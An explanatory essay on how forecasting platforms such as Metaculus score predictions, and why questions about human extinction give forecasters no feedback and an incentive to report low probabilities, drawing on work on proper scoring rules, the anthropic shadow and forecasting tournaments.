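# Feedback and scoring for forecasts of existential catastrophe

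## How platforms score forecasts, and what they ask about extinction

Forecasting platforms are websites where people put probabilities on future events and receive scores once the outcomes are clear. Metaculus, created by the scientists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, has run since 2015. By 2025 its users had submitted more than ten thousand questions, over half of which had an outcome, according to the updated text of *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of the site's exchange-rate forecasts. A forecaster who answers a few hundred such questions builds up a record that other people can use to decide how far to trust her next forecast.

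Some of the questions concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. An extinction question resolves yes only if no humans, or almost none, remain by a stated date, and then nobody would be left to award the scores or care about them. Scoring is supposed to keep forecasters honest and help them learn from their mistakes, so readers have some reason to wonder how a published probability of extinction was produced. How much reason they have depends on how scoring works for ordinary questions.

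### From opening to resolution

On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators edit it before it opens. The author sets a date when forecasting closes and a date by which the answer should be clear. Until the close date, forecasters use a slider to enter the probability they believe, and they can change it whenever they like.

Metaculus illustrates its scoring with a five-day question and three invented forecasters. Alex enters 80% on the first day and leaves it there. Bailey enters 60% and withdraws after the third day. Cedar enters 20% on the second day. The site also displays a community prediction, which is the median of the current forecasts with extra weight on recent ones. It is 70% on the first day, 60% on the next two, and 50% after Bailey withdraws. The event then happens, and Metaculus resolves the question, meaning that it declares the outcome. On the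 score that compares forecasters with one another, Alex finishes with 96 points, Bailey with 10 and Cedar with −106.

To calculate the community prediction, Metaculus takes each forecaster's latest entry, numbers the entries from oldest to newest, and gives entry *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with *N* forecasters, roughly √N new entries are enough to shift the community prediction substantially. By default, an entry expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it.

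Only Metaculus' administrators can resolve a question. Besides yes or no, they can resolve it as "Ambiguous", when nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled", when the question itself is defective. Neither produces a score. One annulled question asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A credible press report could have proved a yse, but proving a no would have taken an unreasonable amount of research. Metaculus explains that forecasters who notice that a question can end only in yes or annulment will start to raise their forecasts on similar questions. It therefore requires every yes-or-no question to have a clear mechanism for both answers.

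An extinction question has the opposite asymmetry. An administrator can resolve it as no on the closing date, but nobody would be left to resolve it as yes. A forecaster who notices this might gradually lower her probability.

### Why a proper rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The obvious rule, which scores her by the probability she put on what happened, is not proper. Under that rule, a 70% forecast scores 0.7 if the event occurs and 0.3 if it does not. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% gives her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. Reporting 90% gives her 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and reporting 100% gives her 0.70, so she can raise her expected score by exaggerating.

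The Brier score is a proper score equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, ranks people by a version of the Brier score that compares them with other forecasters, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The log score is also proper and is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, all others score below zero, and higher scores are better. All the scores in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* are based on the log score.

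Here is what the forecaster who believes 70% can expect under each rule:

| Rule | She reports 70% | She reports 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the outcome (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.61 | −0.76 |

The same result holds for any probability, not just 70%. If she believes *p* and reports *r*, her expected Brier score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Its slope in *r* is 2(r − p), so the score improves until *r* reaches *p* and then gets worse. Her expected log score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), with slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only where r = p. In both cases, the "yes" term favours a higher report and the "no" term a lower one, with her belief determining the weight of each. Without the "yes" term, she would get the best expected score by reporting 0.

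Brier and log scores differ most on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, and that seems right for most rare events. But the log scores differ this much only if the event occurs. If it does not, they are −0.010 and −0.001, and it would take a great many such questions to tell a careful forecaster from a careless one.

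### Points, medals and money

Raw log scores are unfriendly, being negative for practically everyone, so Metaculus converts them into points in two ways. The Baseline score measures a forecast against a coin flip. For a yes-or-no question the formula that Metaculus gives is

Baseline = 100 × (log₂ P + 1),

where *P* is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one would earn 100. The forecaster who believes 70% can expect about +12 points if she reports 70% and about −10 if she reports 90%. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which puts the worst possible Baseline score at −897.

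The Peer score measures a forecast against everybody else's:

Peer = 100 × (ln P − ln G),

where *G* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the outcome. On the fourth day of the five-day question Alex had only Cedar for company, and 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.2) is about 139. One day is a fifth of the question's life, so the day brought Alex 28 points and cost Cedar the same. Peer scores on any question always add up to zero.

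Forecasters' points earn them a place on the leaderboards, medals and, in some tournaments, cash. Each entrant's share of a tournament's prize pool is proportional to the square of her summed Peer scores, but entrants with a negative sum get nothing.

Metaculus averages a score over the whole scheduled life of a question, even if the question resolves early. Forecasters sometimes complain that this reduces the reward for being right. Metaculus defends the rule with the example of an employee who sees a 20% chance of losing her job at this week's review and, if she survives that, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Her honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% from then on. If the average ran only up to the day of resolution, she could enter 99% this week and 5% afterwards, knowing that the 99% would determine her entire score if the review went badly. Her expected score would be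 +68 Baseline points, compared with +36 for forecasting honestly. When the days after an early resolution count as zeros, as they do on Metaculus, her expected score is +56 with the honest forecast and +48 with the exaggerated one.

The fix works on the principle that each day's weight must be set in advance and must not depend on how the question resolves. Like the employee's question, questions about extinction can resolve yes on any day but no only at the end, and the zeros correct for that difference in timing. They don't solve the problem that extinction would leave no score at all.

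Prediction markets rely on trading instead of a scoring formula of this kind. Traders buy and sell shares, using real money on Kalshi and a play currency called mana on Manifold. In the simplest case, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely and buys a share for 60 cents expects to gain 10 cents on average, since she has a 0.7 chance of gaining 40 cents and a 0.3 chance of losing 60. Her purchase pushes the price up. Trading continues until nobody with money to spend thinks the price is worth correcting, and onlookers read that price as a probability. Traders never have to state their beliefs. The price stays sensible because they expect to collect the dollar if they are right.

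### What the platforms ask about extinction

The question that recurs in this subject is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which the user jzima wrote on Metaculus. It opened on November 12, 2017, and is scheduled to close and resolve on January 2, 2100. In October 2025 it had about 1,800 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%. A month later the prediction was still 1%, with about 1,700 forecasters and 374 comments.

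The criteria are stricter than the title suggests. For this question, a human is a biological creature who either descends through live births from the humans of about the year 2000 or could have viable offspring with them. Uploaded minds, AI systems and engineered beings of a different species do not count. The question resolves No if the people who run Metaculus know of even one living human anywhere in the observable universe.

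Some of these rules seem odd for a question this long. A forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime, which here is about eight years, so even one entered on a whim can stay active that long. Under the √N rule, about 42 new entries could noticeably move the published figure. A forecaster who stays at 1% throughout would receive about +99 Baseline points in January 2100 if humanity has survived, or −564 if it has not.

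Other questions cover less severe catastrophes that would leave survivors. Metaculus' Ragnarök series uses two thresholds. Its first question is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within any five-year period by 2100, and the community prediction was 35% in November 2025. A 10% fall from today's population of about eight billion would leave around seven billion people, and Metaculus would very likely still be running to resolve and score the question.

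The follow-up questions are about whether a given type of catastrophe, if it happened, would kill at least 95% of the world's population. For a nuclear catastrophe, forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) put the chance at 5%. For one caused by artificial intelligence, the figure in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) was 30%. These are conditional probabilities and should not be compared directly with the 1%. A 95% fall would leave up to 400 million people, about the world's population in the fourteenth century. It is uncertain whether any of them would be running a forecasting website, though the 2101 resolution date of both questions allows for it. Another question is whether extinction would follow within twenty years if the population fell below 400 million. The 44 people who had answered it by November 2025 put the chance at 22%.

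A yes can be scored only if someone is left who can resolve the question, which is possible after some existential catastrophes and may not be after some lesser ones. A permanent dictatorship over the whole planet might count as an existential catastrophe and still leave billions of people who could, in principle, resolve the question. Conversely, a question about something short of total extinction can be just as hard to score. Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* could resolve yes with several thousand people alive, but they seem unlikely to score forecasts. In January 2025 that question had 44 forecasters, a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. Metaculus publishes a median, so the page showed 1%, and the minority who had entered very high numbers had almost no effect on it.

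In July 2022, Good Judgment Open posted the question *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?*, collected forecasts for three months and then closed it. The site told forecasters at the outset that someone might evaluate their answers in future years, but that it would not score them itself. On Metaculus, by contrast, the 2100 question is still scheduled to be scored like any other.

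## Why extinction questions give forecasters nothing to learn from

If humanity survives the century, someone who answered Metaculus' 2100 extinction question when it opened will have waited 82 years for a No that she could already see for herself.

Extinction questions give forecasters no useful feedback for three reasons. Nobody could observe a yes outcome, a no outcome takes decades to arrive, and the event is presumably rare. Each problem can occur without the other two, though people often conflate them, and solving one may not solve the others.

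### A missing yes, a long wait and a rare event

Suppose a shaky firm hires a forecaster to estimate the chance that it will go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay her at the end of the quarter according to her accuracy. The wait is short, and the event isn't rare, since the chance might be 40%. But the firm won't pay her if it goes bankrupt, so she collects only if it survives. She could still read about the bankruptcy and conclude that her estimate was too low. After extinction, no forecaster would be alive to do the same.

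A forecaster might be asked whether sea level in 2100 will be above a height she thinks it has an even chance of reaching. Tide gauges will settle the question, and people will be there to read them whatever the outcome. The only problem is the date, because a forecaster who is forty today will never find out how she did and so can't use the result to improve her next forecast.

A yearly question about a type of accident that happens once a century is an example of rarity on its own. The forecaster gets a result every January, and her employer will pay her in full whether the answer is yes or no. The answer will probably be no in every year of her career.

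Asking about shorter periods gives forecasters feedback sooner, and pooling similar events from many places can make up for their rarity. Neither method lets a forecaster be scored on an extinction question that resolves yes. If the question is whether humanity will be extinct by Friday, she can receive a score on Saturday only if the answer was no.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding people for information that nobody can check. He sorts the problems by who can observe the truth and when, which gives him four classes:

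- The person asking never observes the truth. A patient in a drug trial reports her side effects, or an adviser predicts the results of a policy that the government then doesn't adopt. Lehmann also puts long-term forecasts here, because we may not live to see the outcome.
- The person asking will observe the truth later. A manager wants to know next quarter's demand for a product. This is ordinary forecasting, and proper scoring rules work.
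- The respondent observed the truth in the past, and nobody can observe it now. A police officer questions a witness to a crime.
- Observing the truth makes the reward worthless. Lehmann's examples are a firm that may go bankrupt next quarter and a pandemic that may become a global catastrophe.

Long-term forecasts don't quite fit his scheme, since the forecaster can't see 2100 any better than the person asking her. Still, the scheme distinguishes the sea-level forecast from the bankruptcy forecast, and it shows that an extinction question for 2100 has both problems. The pandemic example is milder than extinction because most experts would survive most pandemics. Lehmann claims only that the prospect of rewards after a catastrophe would not engage them.

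Proper scoring rules still work when a forecast is unlikely to be checked, as Lehmann points out, because a small chance of being scored multiplies every expected score by the same constant. A researcher could ask for forecasts of whether ten studies would replicate, rerun only one of them, and still give the forecasters a reason to be honest about all ten. This works because the chance of a check does not depend on the answer. A forecast of extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so the forecaster has a reason to report a low probability.

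The person asking could pay for the forecast in advance instead of scoring it. Lehmann objects that working out what one believes takes effort, and a forecaster who gets the same fee with or without that effort has no financial reason to make it.

### A thousand questions to tell 1% from 0.1%

Even when forecasters can see every outcome, rare events teach slowly. Imagine a long series of unrelated events, each with a true chance of 1%. One forecaster says 1% every time, and a careless one says 0.1%. When an event happens, the careful forecaster's log score beats her rival's by ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303. When it doesn't happen, she falls behind by ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.00905. Her average gain per question is therefore

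0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.014 nats,

a nat being the unit of any score that uses natural logarithms.

That is a small gain with a lot of noise around it. On a single question her lead has a standard deviation of about 0.23, some sixteen times the average. Over *n* questions the expected lead grows in proportion to *n*, and the noise in proportion to √n, so the lead reaches two standard deviations when

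0.014n = 2 × 0.23 × √n,

which gives an *n* of roughly 1,070. At one question a year, that would take a millennium. After the first hundred questions there is still a 37% chance that the careless forecaster is ahead, because that is the chance that none of the hundred events has happened.

The Brier score needs even more questions for the same comparison, about 1,960. More common events require far fewer. If the true chance is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while the other says 3%, about 27 questions are enough under the log score. If the true chance is 0.1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while the other says 0.01%, the log score needs nearly 11,000.

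All of this assumes that someone records the yes outcomes. The table below shows the total log scores of four forecasters, each of whom uses a single probability for all 1,000 questions. Ten of the questions resolve yes, and the last column leaves those ten out.

| Forecast on every question | All 1,000 questions | The 990 noes only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −127.3 | −104.3 |
| 1% | −56.0 | −9.9 |
| 0.1% | −70.1 | −1.0 |
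| 0% | −∞ | 0 |

On the full record, the forecaster who says 1% comes first, as she should. Without the questions that resolved yes, the lower forecast always scores better, and someone who says zero every time gets a perfect score. Adding questions would normally reduce the noise in the scores, but here there is none, because the 0.1% forecaster beats the 1% forecaster on every question. Each new question only widens the gap. On Metaculus, everyone who always forecast the 0.1% minimum would tie for first place.

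Extinction would end the series of questions, not just remove one result from it. But anyone still around to check the scores would see the same record, in which every question had resolved "no."

### Is survival evidence of low risk?

The forecaster who said 0.1% might reply that she deserves her lead. Humanity is still here, and perhaps that's because the risk is low.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, warned against drawing this sort of comfort from the past. Their argument starts from a simple model, which Ćirković had introduced in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, occurred in some past period, and *Q* the chance that humans survive one. Two kinds of history leave somebody to study the geology: those without an eruption, which have probability 1 −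 P, and those with an eruption that humans survived, which have probability PQ. The chance that a survivor finds an eruption in her past is therefore

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, the estimate based on history comes to 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, a ratio that Ćirković and his co-authors call the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. They conclude that we should put no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. The catastrophes missing from the record are in what they call the anthropic shadow.

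Ćirković and colleagues criticize a 1983 argument by Hut and Rees about the safety of particle colliders. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider could reach in the near future, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed any other outcome. They prefer the approach of Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), who used the Earth's age to try to avoid this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* If cosmic events frequently destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction arrived. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such events are rare.

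In the main published reply, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the overconfidence calculation uses only one of a survivor's two pieces of evidence. A survivor knows how many eruptions there have been, and also that humanity got through all those periods, which would have been unlikely if eruptions were common and usually fatal.

A small example shows how the two combine. Suppose humanity has lasted eleven periods and finds exactly one eruption in its past, with *Q* still at 0.1. Compare an eruption chance of 1/2 per period with one of 1/11:

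- Humanity had about a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven periods at the high rate and a 39% chance at the low one. Survival therefore favours the low rate by about 280 to 1.
- Given that humanity lasted, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the high rate.
- Together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 70 to 1.

Ćirković and his co-authors are right that, among survivors, a quiet record is compatible with a dangerous world. But survival is much stronger evidence against a dangerous world, and the best estimate given both is the observed frequency, one in eleven. Thomas describes the failure to count survival as a form of base-rate neglect, like reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

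Thomas compares the absence of events that nobody could survive to a coin landing tails 1,000 times in a row, which would lead anyone watching to conclude that heads is very unlikely. A natural objection is that the person watching the coin could have seen heads, whereas no human could have seen a fatal eruption in humanity's past. Thomas answers by imagining Jill, a Martian who has been following events on Earth and whose existence doesn't depend on them. Jill can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, her contemporary on Earth, knows the same facts about the planet's history. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

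Supporters of the anthropic shadow often use a different analogy, a fishing net with six-inch holes. The net catches only large fish, whatever else is in the pond, so the catch is no evidence about small ones. Thomas accepts this, but adds that if somebody who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes would themselves be evidence that there were no small fish. One therefore has to ask what the size of the holes is evidence of, as well as what the net could have caught. Similarly, one has to ask what humanity's survival so far is evidence of.

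Thomas's argument seems stronger, but it assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will ever be. Philosophers disagree about that assumption, and Thomas expects it to be controversial. A forum post titled *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the correction, but is labelled "extremely uncertain".

If Thomas is right, survival is good evidence about natural risks because *Homo sapiens* has existed for a long time, about 200,000 years. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, in which surviving that long is a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. Even the higher rate implies only about a 0.5% chance of extinction between now and 2100.

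For risks that people create, the record is much shorter, and Ćirković and colleagues say that deep history generally has little to offer. Suppose two forecasters had disagreed every year since 1945 about the chance that humans would wipe themselves out in the following twelve months, one saying 1% and the other 0.1%. The one who said 0.1% would have scored better in all 81 years. But a world with a constant 1% annual risk had a 44% chance of lasting this long, and a world with a 0.1% risk had a 92% chance, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Someone who started out thinking 1% much more plausible would have little reason to change her mind, and the better scores are only weak evidence of skill.

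### Why tournaments fit the subject badly

Forecasting tournaments have a good record of finding accurate people. Their best-known successes came in contests run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The contests identified "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the winning programme's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts.

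The organisers chose those questions because experts gave the events between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, which would let good forecasters stand out, and because the answers would come soon. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but admit that nobody knows how quickly. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether their selection and training could produce teams that cope with extreme risks. Their critics argue that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such events, and that even then the answer would come from a single run of history.

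Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk. They describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve next year have clear answers, but people can dispute their relevance to extinction. Questions about the long-run danger are plainly relevant, but they may resolve too late for anyone to act on the answers.

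The delay may also make the forecasts worse. Karger and his co-authors think people need rapid feedback to learn. They expect people who must wait ten or twenty years for a result to feel less accountable for it, and they cite Tetlock's finding that forecasters who face delayed feedback make bolder predictions and rely more on their favourite theories. This was especially true of "hedgehogs", his name for experts who see the world through one big idea.

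People tend to give very small probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them, and otherwise to ignore them. They can also contradict themselves without noticing, for instance by putting the chance of a war anywhere in the world below the combined chance of a war in each region. In ordinary tournaments, bad scores would eventually expose some of these mistakes. For existential risk, Karger and colleagues would have participants practise beforehand in simulated worlds, where they can make judgments below 1% and see how those turn out, and would also score forecasters against one another, which gives feedback within days.

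Motivating forecasters is another of their ten challenges. Their ideal recruit combines an intense desire to preserve sentient life with a "monastic commitment" to accuracy. They concede that few people fit this description, and propose testing different combinations of recognition and money to motivate the rest.

Metaculus prefers log scores to Brier scores for rare events. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens, and no later forecast can offset that. But if the event were extinction, nobody would be left to record the penalty, so a forecaster who said zero would keep her perfect score under either rule.

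## What the missing score does to a forecaster's best answer

Zero is a forecaster's best answer only if a score after the catastrophe is worth nothing to her. After a smaller disaster, she might be alive, the platform might still be running, and she might still care a little about her points. Her best answer would then be between zero and the probability she believes, and can be found with a short calculation.

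### How far below her belief she should report

Suppose she believes that the catastrophe has probability *p*, and she reports *q*. A strictly proper rule, meaning one under which honesty is her only best strategy, gives her a score of S(q, yes) if the catastrophe happens and S(q, no) if it doesn't. Higher scores are better. Let the payment weight *w* be how much a point is worth to her after the catastrophe, relative to its worth without one. A weight of 1 means that it is worth the same, and a weight of 0 that it is worth nothing. What she can expect from reporting *q* is

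(1 − p) S(q, no) + wp S(q, yes).

Unless *w* is 1, the multipliers 1 − p and wp don't add up to 1. Dividing the whole expression by their sum fixes that, and it can't change which report is best, because the sum doesn't contain *q*. The result is

(1 − q\*) S(q, no) + q\* S(q, yes), where q\* = wp / (1 − p + wp).

This is the expected score of an ordinary forecaster who believes q\* and gets the full score either way. Her best report is q\*, so it is also the best report for the forecaster who believes *p*.

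| She believes | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.52% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 0% |

The pattern is simpler in odds, since the weight multiplies them. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a weight of 0.1 turns that into 1 to 90, or about 1.1%.

If a no always produces a score and a yes does so with probability *w*, then q\* is also the probability of catastrophe *given that she gets a score*. The rule still rewards her for honestly reporting a probability, but it is this conditional one rather than the overall probability of catastrophe. For extinction, the conditional probability is zero.

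This derivation is original, but its result is the two-outcome case of a known theorem, which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) credits to Gneiting and Ranjan. When a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by multiplying each outcome's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Lerch and colleagues were worried about the opposite habit of checking forecasts only after a disaster. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, though Italy's supreme court later acquitted the scientists. People who expect such scrutiny have a reason to predict disaster every time. In one of the simulations, an "extremist" forecaster deliberately aimed 2.5 standard deviations too high. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average log penalty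 was 5.90, against 1.22 for an ideal forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's penalty was lower, at 1.88 against 2.30. Extinction forecasts, by contrast, can be scored only when the disaster doesn't happen, so scoring favours people who never predict one.

Calibration checks test whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. They have the same problem, according to *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022). When a record can contain only "no" outcomes, every probability above zero looks too high.

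Changing the scoring formula can't help when *w* is zero. For any score f(q) that the platform awards after a no, the forecaster expects to receive (1 − p) f(q), which is largest at the same *q* whether *p* is 1% or 50%. If *w* were above zero and the platform knew it, it could divide the yes score by *w*, offering ten times the points to someone with a weight of 0.1. But *w* depends on each forecaster's prospects and on what she cares about, and the platform can't look it up.

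### Why a reader cannot work backwards

Readers see only the published number, but anyone who knew *w* could also correct it. A report of 1% would mean a belief of about 2% from a forecaster with a weight of 0.5, and about 9% from one with a weight of 0.1.

Economists call this the identification problem, and it affects any attempt to infer beliefs from bets. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it were worth twice as much, then by the formula she would bet as though his chance were 18%. Leonard Savage, who helped to found the theory of subjective probability, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with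 it until something better comes along".

Tsakas offers a way around this problem. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. A researcher asks the wife to make two bets on which one he got, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he doesn't. Within each case she doesn't care which pill it was, so the difference in the value of money no longer matters. Say she puts the chance of a placebo at 20% if he recovers and 60% if he doesn't. The overall chance of a placebo is 50%, so she must put his overall chance of recovery at 25%. His chance of recovering on the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 10%, which is the belief the researcher wanted to learn.

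In principle this could work for a catastrophe with survivors, even if money were worth much less to them. For extinction, one of the two bets would pay out only if nobody was alive, so the forecaster would have no reason to take care over that bet.

### Why delay is different

A long wait also makes a score worth less, but it needn't change the best report. If she values a point in the distant future at a fraction *d* of a point today, she expects

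d × [(1 − p) S(q, no) + p S(q, yes)],

and the best *q* is still *p*. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a point in January 2100 is worth about 0.11 of a point in October 2026. Someone who believes 10% should still say 10%, although she has less reason to spend an afternoon working out whether she really believes it.

Lehmann remarks that a proper rule stays proper when multiplied by a constant chance of verification, which relies on the same cancellation. Suppose a platform checks a forecast with probability *a* if the answer is yes and *b* if it is no. The payment weight is a/b. If both probabilities are one in ten, the weight is 1 and the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. For extinction, *a* is zero, so the weight is zero whatever *b* is. More thorough checking would raise only *b*, making the reward for reporting a low probability more certain.

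A forecaster who expects to be dead by 2100 in any case, and doesn't care about her posthumous record, gains nothing from her score under either outcome. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and her score gives her no reason to report either a low probability or her honest one.

Delay distorts a forecaster's best answer when one outcome would arrive much sooner than the other. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell who had answered a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He wrote that a yes would earn him a lot of points, but that a no could come only in about five years, when he probably wouldn't care. Points from a yes therefore mattered more to him than points from a no. If they mattered five times as much,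 and he believed the probability of a case was 10%, his best report would have been 36%.

### What the temptation is worth in points

If a forecaster on Metaculus believes the probability is 5% but is considering entering the minimum of 0.1%, her Baseline points (ignoring the averaging over time) are as follows.

| | She reports 5% | She reports 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | +92.6 | +99.9 |
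| Humanity goes extinct | −332.2 | −896.6 |
| Expected, if both outcomes count | +71.4 | +50.0 |
| Expected, if extinction counts for nothing | +88.0 | +94.9 |

By reporting 0.1% instead of 5%, the forecaster gains about 7 points if humanity survives and loses 564 if it doesn't, though she would never suffer that loss. For 5% to be the better entry, she would have to value a point after extinction at more than roughly a quarter of an ordinary point.

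Seven points is a small gain but not a trivial one on Metaculus, where the average Baseline score on all resolved questions was 13 as of November 2023, according to the site. Metaculus also keeps separate rankings for long-range and short-range questions, so she would be competing with people who had faced similar temptations.

Peer scores make the honest forecasters pay for her gain. Imagine that 100 people all believe 5%. If they all report it, everyone's Peer score is zero. If one of them switches to 0.1% and humanity survives, she receives

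100 × (ln 0.999 − ln 0.95) ≈ 5.0 points,

and each of the other 99 loses about 0.05. That is a small tax, but it grows as more people switch. When fifty have done so, each of them is 2.5 points up and each honest forecaster is 2.5 points down. An honest forecaster who held out alone would lose 5 points.

Switching gains each person the same 5 points whatever the others do, because her score depends on her own entry minus an average she doesn't control. For comparison, the median Peer score on resolved questions was 2. Once all 100 have switched, everyone's score is back at zero and the published forecast has fallen from 5% to 0.1%.

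Forecasters may not give the answer that would maximise their score, since a few points awarded in 2100 may be a weak reason to misstate the chance of human extinction. Markets create a similar problem, with money in place of points.

### Survivors, conditions and the 0.1% floor

A catastrophe with survivors usually gives a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the world's population will fall by a tenth within some five-year period. She gives herself a 90% chance of surviving, and thinks she would then care half as much about her points. Her weight is 0.45 and her best report is 16%. Impatience might raise her report, since the question could resolve yes this decade but can't resolve no until 2100.

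If the population fell by 95%, her chance of surviving might be one in twenty, and the chance that the other survivors kept Metaculus going might be one in ten. The weight is then at most 0.005. If she believed the probability was 5%, her best report would be 0.03%, so for scoring purposes this question is nearly as bad as one about extinction.

Metaculus wouldn't accept 0.03%, because its minimum is 0.1%. That minimum takes effect once a forecaster's weight is below about 0.02 if she believes 5%, or below about 0.1 if she believes 1%. It hardly reduces the temptation to understate the risk, because an entry of 0.1% already earns all but 0.14 of the 100 points available. It does force anyone who sincerely believes one in a million to enter a number a thousand times too high. An entry at the minimum can therefore come from a real sceptic or from someone who is privately quite worried. In January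 2025, the range shown around the 1% median on jzima's question ran from 0.1% to 8%, so its lower end was at the minimum.

Making a question conditional on another event doesn't restore the missing score. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One copy of the page shows 70 forecasters, a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. A forecaster gets a score only if AGI arrives, but the chance of that multiplies the expected-score terms for both outcomes, so it cancels, just as delay does. The best answer follows the same formula, with *p* as the chance of extinction given AGI. If AGI came soon, forecasters would have a short wait for a no, but they would still get no score for a yes.

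Sometimes the condition in a forecasting question is a disaster. Metaculus, for example, has a question on whether humans will go extinct within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. After such a collapse, even a "no" might go unscored because the survivors would have more urgent things to do. That reduces what a forecaster could gain by reporting a low probability. Any remaining incentive still favours reporting zero, but the community prediction is far enough above zero that many forecasters plainly did not fully follow that incentive.

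Forecasters have no incentive to shade their answers when a question is conditional on human extinction, because no answer could earn anyone a point. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022) has 93 forecasters and a community prediction of 40%. On Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), 66 forecasters gave a median date of March 2046 for the last human's death. Without an incentive to shade, answers to these questions are less distorted than answers about whether extinction will happen at all, but forecasters also get no reward for thinking about them carefully.

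### Faults that a platform can repair

Sempere and Lawsen describe several other ways in which platforms reward people for something other than their best forecast. Most of these affect ordinary questions that somebody will be able to resolve, and changing the rules can often fix them.

Sempere and Lawsen's main example is the version of the Brier score then used by Good Judgment Open and related sites. Metaculus corrects for early resolution by counting the remaining days as zeros, but this version did not. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves no after a year. Those two weeks make up a forecaster's whole score after a yes, but only 2/52 of it after a no. They calculate that someone who believes 10% should report 74%. The formula for q\* gives the same answer with a payment weight of 26, the ratio of a year to two weeks.

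They also say that a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% should report 99.86% if a two-year question might resolve yes after one day. That figure looks like a mistake, because their own formula gives about 88%, but even 88% is far above what the forecaster believes.

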